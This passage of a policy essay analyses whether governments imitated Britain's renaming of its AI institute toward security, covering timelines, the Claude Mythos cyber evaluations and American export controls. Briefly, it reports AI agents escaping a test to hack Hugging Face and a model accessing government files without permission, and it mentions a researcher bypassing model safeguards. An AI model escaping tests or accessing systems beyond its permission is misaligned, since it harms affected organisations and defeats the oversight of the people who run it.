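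All three exercises and the American absence came before the renaming, so the new name cannot have caused the absence. No published exercise yet shows that a title without "safety" has brought the Americans back to joint testing, if members hoped it would. The report on the agents exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), came out the month after the change and uses the Network's new name, but it still describes the work as a test of "agentic safety".

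Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after the third. The three were about four months apart on average, and at that pace four more would have followed by November 2026. The Network may have run tests that it did not publish, and pairs of members have continued to test or hold workshops together.

### Whether the Network is now nominal

Rost wrote that the Network had frayed and that its coordinating function was "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. He is right about the third exercise, and the lack of published tests since then also supports him. But the United States stayed in the Network. It sent a representative to Vancouver, hosted the meeting in San Diego and supplied the guidance that the best-practice document is mainly based on.

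Kim's account is more favourable. He told Yoo in July 2025 that members had agreed to keep working together on safety research despite their diverging approaches. He also told THE AI that his institute was working with Britain and Singapore on deepfakes, tests in several languages and the security of groups of agents. Kim had an interest in making the Network look healthy, since cooperation is one of his institute's legal tasks, but other evidence supports him. At the time of the Vancouver meeting, Australia and Canada led the publication of a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, and a year later the members produced the Seoul guidance. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, called the Network one of the summits' "most tangible policy innovations". She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies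 and civil society, and wants to link the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI.

It is therefore too strong to call the Network as a whole "nominal", but fair to describe its joint testing that way. The members have moved from running tests together to agreeing how others should run them. Governments that disagree find this easier, because guidance on method does not require them to choose which dangers to look for, share secret results or comment on a particular company's model.

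The Network also has no control over access to the models. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities had judged them secure. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the UK institute would be able to test them before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quoted him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If the UK institute, which coordinates the Network, needed American consent to test the newest models, members with less influence in Washington have little chance of early access, however well they follow the shared guidance.

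### Summits, the Paris declaration and the G7

The summits from which the institutes grew had dropped "safety" from their titles by May 2024, nine months before the British renaming. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in 2023, South Korea the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, France the AI Action Summit in 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in 2026. Although its title omitted the word, the Seoul summit produced a statement on cooperation in "AI Safety Science" and the idea for the Network.

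The British and American refusal to sign the Paris declaration is also hard to interpret. Rost calls the declaration a statement on AI safety, whereas Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes it as discussing AI ethics. A government may reject a declaration because of a single passage, so refusing to sign does not show that it opposed the parts about danger. Kyle gave his warning in Munich about loss of control only days after Britain refused to sign.

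The G7 leaders' statement on AI from their 2025 summit in Canada looks like stronger evidence. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in it. The leaders promised to promote prosperity, meet AI's demand for energy and help small companies adopt the technology. The dangers they mentioned were strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers had covered biological threats and models that copy themselves.

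Kraus saw the statement as part of a wider retreat by liberal democracies. He also cited the two renamings, the change of tone at the Paris summit and the Munich Security Conference, NATO's plan to adopt new technology faster, and the European Commission's withdrawal of a proposed law on liability for AI. He gave most weight to the Trump administration's influence but did not think it explained everything. France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when it was also trying to protect the French AI company Mistral. Competition with China, lobbying and evidence that AI was profitable also contributed to the retreat.

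Kraus makes a good case that leaders talked less about danger in 2025, but a weaker one that governments did less about it. He counted South Korea's AI law as a sign of retreat because commentators called it friendlier to innovation than the European one, but it also gave South Korea's safety institute its legal basis. He acknowledged that several institutes were still testing together and that Britain and Canada had signed an agreement, but called such work increasingly the exception. Since he wrote in August 2025, the Network has dropped "safety" from its name, which supports his argument. But Japan has ordered its institute to test frontier models and Germany has set up its own institute, both of which weaken it.

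The G7 statement is also a bad measure of what its signatories do at home. Canada hosted the summit and Japan took part, and both countries kept "safety" in the names of their institutes. Within weeks Canada had joined Britain in funding research on how to keep AI under control. The leaders called their text a statement on AI *for Prosperity*, which matters because a separate statement on risks would presumably have used different words.

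### What word counts can and cannot show

Word counts are most useful for comparing the same kind of text written by the same group at different times. The Network's 2024 mission statement and its February 2026 consensus text are fairly close to this. The word "safety" disappears from the later text except as part of an old name, which is good evidence that the members no longer wanted, or could no longer agree, to present safety as their common purpose.

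The count cannot show how many members had changed their minds. Suppose any of ten members could block a word, and each independently had a 10% chance of objecting to it. The word would then disappear from their joint texts 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), even though only one member in ten would object on average. The Network's voting rules are not public, but THE AI reports that three objectors were enough to stop two proposed names in July, which fits this pattern.

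Authors can also write about a danger without using the word "safety". For example, the best-practice document gives the risk of criminals using a model for cyber-attacks as a possible reason to test it. A search for "safety" would miss that passage but would find the title of a Singaporean guide the document cites.

Later edits can distort a count too. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) first appeared in July 2025, when the Network still had "safety" in its title. The department updated the page in June 2026, and the page now gives the new name of the group that ran the test. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had founded the Network in November 2024, seven months before any body had that name. Anyone relying on these pages would date both changes too early.

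## Why countries moved or stayed

Officials outside Britain and the United States seldom cited the 2025 name changes as a reason for doing more about security. They usually cited AI-assisted hacking and, from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in particular. The timing is mostly consistent with their explanation, although Japan and South Korea had begun doing more a few months before Anthropic announced the model.

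### The order of events

The last column of the timeline marks decisions that committed governments other than Britain's and America's to new security work on AI, whether or not a safety institute would do the work.

| Date | Event | New security work abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its institute | |
| 3 June 2025 | The American government announces the US Center | |
| 22 October 2025 | The head of the Korean institute says that institutes are turning to malicious use | No, only a remark |
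| November 2025 | Australia sets up an AI Safety Institute | No |
| Early December 2025 | The Network drops "safety" from its name | No |
| 23 December 2025 | Japan's first AI plan asks its institute to add measures on security | Yes, 10 months after the British change |
| 9 February 2026 | South Korea's internet agency opens an AI security division | Yes, 12 months after the British change |
| February to March 2026 | South Korea adopts its AI Action Plan and creates a special committee on security | Yes, 12 to 13 months after the British change |
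| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK institute reports on it by 14 April | |
| April to May 2026 | South Korea holds emergency meetings and adopts a plan against AI hacking | Yes, 1 to 7 weeks after Mythos |
| 25 May 2026 | The British and Australian institutes sign an agreement | Partly |
| 8 June 2026 | Germany's National Security Council decides to set up an institute | Yes, 9 weeks after Mythos |
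| 12 to 30 June 2026 | The United States puts export controls on two Anthropic models | |
| 14 July 2026 | Japan orders its institute to test frontier models for threats to national security | Yes, 14 weeks after Mythos |
| 16 July 2026 | South Korea announces a national AI model for cybersecurity | Yes, 14 weeks after Mythos |
| 18 to 21 September 2026 | Canada convenes ministers, and about 20 leaders call for control of frontier models | No, mainly about human control |
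| 24 September 2026 | Politico reports that Washington wants new models kept from British testers | |
| 12 October 2026 | Britain says its institute can test the newest models | |
| October 2026 | Britain and Canada renew their partnership | Partly |
| December 2026 | South Korea's science ministry is due to announce AI safety measures | Not yet known |

No government in the table took on new security work in the first ten months after the British renaming. This counts against quick imitation, but it is compatible with ordinary administrative delay or with learning, which takes longer. Japan's parliament passed the law that called for an AI plan in May 2025, so the Japanese government would have published a plan around that time whatever Britain did.

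The seven entries marked "yes" cluster after Mythos, though less neatly than officials' accounts suggest. There were 563 days from the British renaming to the end of August 2026, and 146 of them (26%) came after 7 April. If the entries were evenly spread, about two of the seven would fall after that date, but four did. Four or more would fall there by chance about 8% of the time, or 3% for five or more if the Australian agreement counts as an eighth entry. Both percentages overstate the evidence, because four of the seven entries are Korean and one Korean decision probably led to the next.

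The three entries from before Mythos all fall in the 15 weeks before it. Something was therefore already prompting these governments to act by the winter of 2025, possibly just the steady improvement of models at hacking. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reported that in November 2025 the UK institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Capabilities would grow nearly threefold a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

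Kim Myung-joo, the head of the Korean institute, noticed a change of direction even earlier. In an interview for *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025), he said that the leading institutes were moving away from hypothetical threats posed by foundation models and towards the malicious use of AI tools. He said this more than five months before Mythos, so Mythos cannot explain the change. Kim was describing other institutes as well as his own, and the two most prominent had just changed their names and stated purposes. His remark is therefore good evidence that people inside the Network knew about the British and American turn and took it seriously, but weaker evidence that he followed it. In the same interview he said he would use a sharp increase in 2026 funding to expand testing capacity, and a year later he was still talking about exam cheating and careless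 agents.

### Claude Mythos as a common shock

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test skills separately, so the institute had also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours.

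Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The institute warned that its networks had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results did not show whether Mythos could break into a well-protected system. By May, according to The Decoder, a newer version of Mythos had completed all of the institute's attack simulations.

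South Korea's actions were consistent with a government responding to a shock. About a week after the announcement, it called emergency meetings with large technology companies and security experts (OECD, *South Korea Holds Emergency Meetings Over AI Cybersecurity Threats*, 2026). By the end of April, the science ministry was preparing emergency guidelines for companies while members of parliament urged it to hurry (Lee, *South Korea steps up cyberdefenses after Anthropic Mythos raises alarms*, 2026). The financial regulator met with banks' security chiefs on 22 May (Financial Services Commission, *Vice Chairman presides over meeting on cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

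Korea's reasons were local. At the science minister Bae Kyung-hoon's meeting with companies and academics on 8 May, an unnamed company told participants how attackers could use another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to find weaknesses and get into accounts. A ministry official, Choi Woo-hyuk, said afterwards that the bigger worry was a flood of newly discovered flaws, because many Korean organisations run old systems that they cannot repair immediately. The British and American announcements of 2025 contained nothing to suggest this argument. Choi also said that some of those present thought Mythos overrated, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Responds to 'Mythos Security Shock'* (2026).

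On 29 May the ministry announced a plan that gave the president's National Security Office the central role. Under the plan, the internet agency KISA would set up a centre to collect reports of flaws and repairs and pass them to about 28,000 company security chiefs. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats* (2026) connects the plan with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to search their own software for flaws. The participants had found more than 16,000 by May.

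Germany does not belong to the Network, yet its National Security Council acted nine weeks after the announcement. German lobbyists had been asking for an institute since at least 2025, so Mythos may have affected the timing of the decision more than its content.

Japan's cabinet revised its AI plan partly because of Mythos, according to The Nation, but the first plan had already asked the institute for measures on security. Officials who want a larger budget have good reason to cite an alarming new model, and both the Japanese and the Korean governments could cite Mythos in support of work they had already begun. Mythos probably made that work larger and faster, but it cannot have started it.

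### What governments learned from the UK institute

Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as Britain's technology secretary, said in late April 2026 that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the UK institute, and she connected this interest with its tests of Mythos. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that she hoped to work with France, Germany and Canada in particular. Kendall was praising a body in her own department, and in that report she does not say which countries had asked for help or what they had asked for.

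The governments that did the learning provide better evidence. In May 2026 Japanese officials circulated a notice about cyber risks from advanced AI. The notes in the copy that Kashiwa City (2026) put online refer to the UK institute's evaluation of Mythos and to advice from CISA, the American cyber defence agency. Kim's praise for British testing and the Japanese cabinet's use of the UK institute as a benchmark for size are further evidence. In each case the foreign official was interested in how the institute tested models, what it had found or how many people it employed.

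Some lessons of the Mythos report had nothing to do with an institute's purpose. The model was still improving when the testers reached their limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison passed on the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion from this result that, to make a system safe, its owner must spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will. A minister who accepted that would want money and access to the best models, and renaming the institute would not help.

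Willison's post also calls the UK institute the "AI Safety Institute", 14 months after the renaming, and The Decoder's headline calls it Britain's "AI safety agency". If people who follow the field closely had missed the new name, it was probably not what influenced ministers in Seoul or Berlin.

Other governments could still have learned indirectly to favour the security frame. The British institute's early access to Mythos was a visible success, and they might have credited it to the institute's turn towards national security. They could equally have credited it to the institute's 200 staff, its large budget, or agreements with companies that predated the renaming. These explanations are very hard to separate from abroad. There is some reason to prefer the last three, since the institute was already testing unreleased models under its old name in 2024.

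### American control of access to models

If the US government pressured other governments over their institutes, its strongest leverage would be access to American models. It showed twice in 2026 that it could cut off that access.

The first time was on 12 June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyber-attacks, and that Amazon's chief executive had told officials about it. Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models that had been on sale for months, but it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Two weeks later Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. His letter also had to exempt those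 organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it.

CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on how it would release future ones, and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first major use of export controls on AI models themselves rather than chips. Reddie doubted the legal basis was settled. Export law deals with goods and information that cross a border, but Anthropic's models stay on machines in the United States and foreigners use them over the internet.

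The second case targeted a foreign institute more directly. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an unnamed official's reason for the request, "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

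It is unclear how much access Britain lost. Henry de Zoete, by then the director of the UK institute, had told a parliamentary committee earlier in September that the institute did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. But he also wrote that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. If the policy covered every new model, American officials must have finished with Astra in time for the British to test it before release. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit carried a report that he had lobbied for the change, and that he himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III at which ministers and technology executives had talked.

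None of these accounts mentions an institute's name or purpose as a condition of access. In September, Washington singled out Britain, whose institute had "Security" in its title, so a government could have had little confidence that renaming its own institute to please the Americans would work. The title made no difference in June, because Anthropic had switched the models off for everybody. Washington addressed its demands to companies, so it could keep a model from a foreign government's testers without that government's agreement.

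Dependence on American models may still push institutes towards security in future. American officials deciding which foreign bodies may see a powerful hacking model will presumably prefer those with vetted staff, secure computers and links to intelligence agencies. Institutes that want early access would then have a reason to acquire all three, and might have less time for other work. But this incentive became obvious only in June 2026, so it cannot explain what Japan and South Korea did the previous winter.

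### Competition and national models

Japan and South Korea responded to the same dependence by promising to build more AI of their own. On 16 July Bae said that South Korea would have a national cybersecurity model by the end of the year, made by training an existing Korean model on security data. He admitted that Korean AI was not yet good enough to meet the threat. The Korea Times reported his announcement in the context of the sudden American export controls of the month before.

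Bae had promised security models of this kind on 8 May, five weeks before Washington acted, so the controls did not start the project, though they may have made it more urgent. At the time, Korean concern was about a private company's choice of partners. Anthropic had left South Korea out of Glasswing, and Financial News' *AI Security Alliance 'Glasswing' Leaves Korea Out* (2026) asked whether the country would miss its chance to prepare. In April the vice minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that the government was sounding out both Anthropic and OpenAI about joining talks on security models, according to Digital Today (2026). Under the May plan, South Korea would seek access to foreign models through an OpenAI programme for trusted governments and begin moving its cyber defences to Korean technology in 2027.

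Fear of losing out to other countries played some part in the Korean case, since Bae warned that weak security could endanger Korea's ambition to be among the world's top three in AI. But his reasons for that ambition were unrelated to the US Center, and he pursued it through companies and KISA. In its July 2026 plan, Japan likewise promised AI for problems specific to Japan, models for particular industries, and AI that controls robots. Neither government loosened its institute's safety task to attract investment, although such loosening would be expected if they were competing with the American standards frame.

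The Korean government evidently saw no difficulty in giving a body called a safety institute a role in a security emergency. On 11 May, Kim attended a meeting where the science ministry and Anthropic discussed Mythos. The ministry was considering whether to join Glasswing and wanted the institute at the centre of its efforts to get access to the model, according to Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026). The institute also discussed working with Anthropic on the safety of generative models, and the ministry promoted its AI law as a foundation for safety and trust.

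### The search for an imitator

No official in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Singapore or Germany appears to have said publicly that their government changed its institute because Britain or America had. Such a statement would be the clearest evidence of imitation. The closest statements came from a German minister, who praised the UK institute as a model, and from Japanese officials, who wrote that leading institutes now stressed "security" and "standards". The Japanese officials were describing a trend, and they went on to recommend a mixture of features from several countries.

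Their silence is weak evidence by itself, but the pattern of change also counts against imitation. Countries copying Britain and the United States should have acted early and changed their institutes' names. Japan took ten months to change its institute's tasks and kept the name, South Korea gave most of the new work to other bodies, and Australia chose the name that Britain had dropped.

Kyle also gave foreign governments little to imitate, because he presented the new name in his written statement to Parliament as a better description of existing work. A government whose own institute had a broader focus could agree with him and conclude that its existing name was accurate.

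Translation errors can make it seem that a country followed the renaming when it did not. The English version of Asia Business Daily's report on the May meeting calls Kim the director of the "Artificial Intelligence Security Institute". The institute had not changed its Korean name, and the translator had presumably chosen the wrong English word for *anjeon* or guessed what the initials AISI stood for. A researcher who searched only the English-language press could wrongly conclude that the Korean institute was renamed the month after Mythos and base a theory on that.

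### A Security Institute and two Safety Institutes

The British government signed agreements with Australia and Canada in 2026. Both are close allies that work wholly or partly in English, so the agreements were a good opportunity for Britain to ask its partners to adopt the new title, if it wanted them to.

Narayan signed the Australian agreement in Canberra on 25 May with Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology. In *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology described closer cooperation on "AI security and safety" between two institutes with different names. The institutes would follow how advanced models could be used in cyber-attacks and to strengthen defences. The department cited new British research on hacking as the reason for urgency, so Mythos and its successors probably influenced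 the agreement's emphasis. Narayan spoke of keeping people safe and said no country could deal with the risks alone.

In May 2024 Britain and Canada announced a "Science of AI Safety Partnership". In October 2026 they renewed it as an "AI security partnership", according to the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The partnership's name therefore changed in the same way as the UK institute's, though the announcement still referred to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. This comes closer to following Britain in name than anything Canada has done with its own bodies. However, the announcement is British, and a British press office would naturally use the British term.

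The agreement's contents also moved towards security. The two governments planned to work on common standards for AI security and exchange information on its challenges. They would send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In June 2026 they had used the alliance's cyber partnership to urge organisations to act on AI-related cyber risk. The technical part of the agreement is more neutral, covering regular exchanges about new capabilities and evaluation methods, and possibly shared staff and coordinated tests.

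Canada was already drawing closer to Britain and the rest of Europe before Mythos. At a meeting of G7 ministers in December 2025, it signed digital and AI agreements with Britain, Germany and the European Union, but none with the United States. CFJC Today's *Canada wraps up G7 tech ministers' meeting after signing EU, U.K. deals* (2025) reported that Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, said Canada still had a strong trade relationship with the United States. Canada's national AI strategy of 4 June 2026 made "security and safety" paramount, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Canada had added the British term "security" to its own term "safety", as the German government did two months later in the title of its institute.

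Both agreements show that British ministers would work with an institute whatever it was called. Partners therefore did not risk British cooperation by keeping "safety", which removes one possible reason for renaming. It also means that Australia and Canada did not have to defend the word against British pressure, so their keeping it is weaker evidence of how strongly they felt.

### The ministers' meeting and the call for control

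Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar cases. By September these incidents were shaping what governments said. The incidents made governments worry about models doing things nobody had asked for, whereas Mythos had made them worry about people who might misuse a model. The newer worry is closer to what the Bletchley Park summit had meant by loss of control.

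Solomon convened a meeting of ministers on 18 September. The British Cabinet Office described them as like-minded and said the subject was cooperation on AI safety. Solomon called them G20 ministers, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The United States belongs to the G20, so at least one of these descriptions is probably incomplete. Four days later he talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release to make sure they did what their makers intended. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had proposed such a body, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

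On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asked United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models reached certain capability levels. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 leaders among the supporters and noted that the text is not binding and names no thresholds.

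The call warns of serious risks to "safety and security" and says that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control. Five of the Network's ten members supported it: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. Britain, France and the United States did not. Japan and South Korea are also missing from the supporters listed in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), though others could still join. An institute's name did not predict whether its government would sign. Japan's and South Korea's national institutes had "safety" in their names, but so did those of Australia, Canada and Singapore, whose leaders supported the call.

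Among the supporters, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country wanted to use AI effectively and that safeguards needed international cooperation because the risks crossed borders. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also quoted him insisting on human control. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted America and China to agree on a pact like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*. In the same week he disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on an Australian government website without permission, which was both a safety failure and a security breach.

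President Trump told the UN General Assembly the next day that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He had been making the same argument for some time, so the leaders who signed knew he opposed their position. This is the closest thing to a public test of how the Network's members behave under pressure, and five of them went against the American position. The pressure was mild, though, and a leader can sign a statement without spending money or passing a law. Japan's and South Korea's absence should not be read as submission to Washington, because Australia depends on the United States for defence as they do, and it signed.

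Canada seems firmly committed to funding AI safety but less committed to leading the international effort. When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading that effort, he pointed to Canadian legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to C$150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, took this to mean that the government was not taking a leading role abroad. Solomon also avoided a question about Trump's wish to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" by saying that Canadians were "not enthusiastic at all about renaming things", at a time when Trump had also tried to rename Lake Ontario. The remark is not evidence about the Canadian institute, though it would make it awkward for Solomon to announce a new name for the institute soon afterwards.

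### How much was copied

Diffusion contributed more to some parts of the turn to security than to others. It explains almost none of the changes in names. The only possible examples are Germany's double title and the label of the British-Canadian partnership, and both have other explanations.

The common shock of Mythos was probably the main cause of changes to the institutes' official tasks. The largest additions came after Mythos, in countries whose officials named the model and described their own weaknesses. If Britain had never renamed its institute, the Korean and Japanese governments would very likely still have reacted to a model that could take over a simulated company network without help. The strongest objection is the Japanese plan of December 2025. Its drafters knew about the UK institute's new name, admired the institute, and added security to their own institute's work before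 the shock, so British influence may have been considerable. But they also widened their institute's work on fairness, which they would not have done if they were imitating Kyle.

Diffusion mattered most for methods. Other governments borrowed from Britain the idea of a large technical staff with early access to models, as well as ways of testing models' hacking skills. British reports also helped them judge how dangerous Mythos was, so even that shock reached them partly through the UK institute. This kind of diffusion began under the old name, with the first institutes of 2023 and 2024, and the renaming seems to have neither helped nor hindered it.

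These judgements rest on public statements, in which officials give the reasons they are happy to defend. The drafts of Japan's first plan would help most, especially any from the spring of 2025 that discuss Kyle's speech and recommend a response. Drafts of the second plan from before 7 April 2026 would show how much of it was already written when Anthropic announced Mythos. For South Korea, a paper in which officials considered and rejected a new name for the institute would help, because governments don't issue press releases about decisions to leave a name unchanged. Minutes of the Vancouver meeting would show why three members objected to the proposed names.

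Evidence of American pressure would be harder to get, because it would be in diplomatic messages and notes of calls between officials, which governments usually keep secret for decades. Interviews could provide some of it, especially those with the institutes' former directors, who may speak more freely now that they no longer have a budget to protect. The interviews should also include staff who deal with American officials about access to models, since they would know whether those officials had ever asked about an institute's name.
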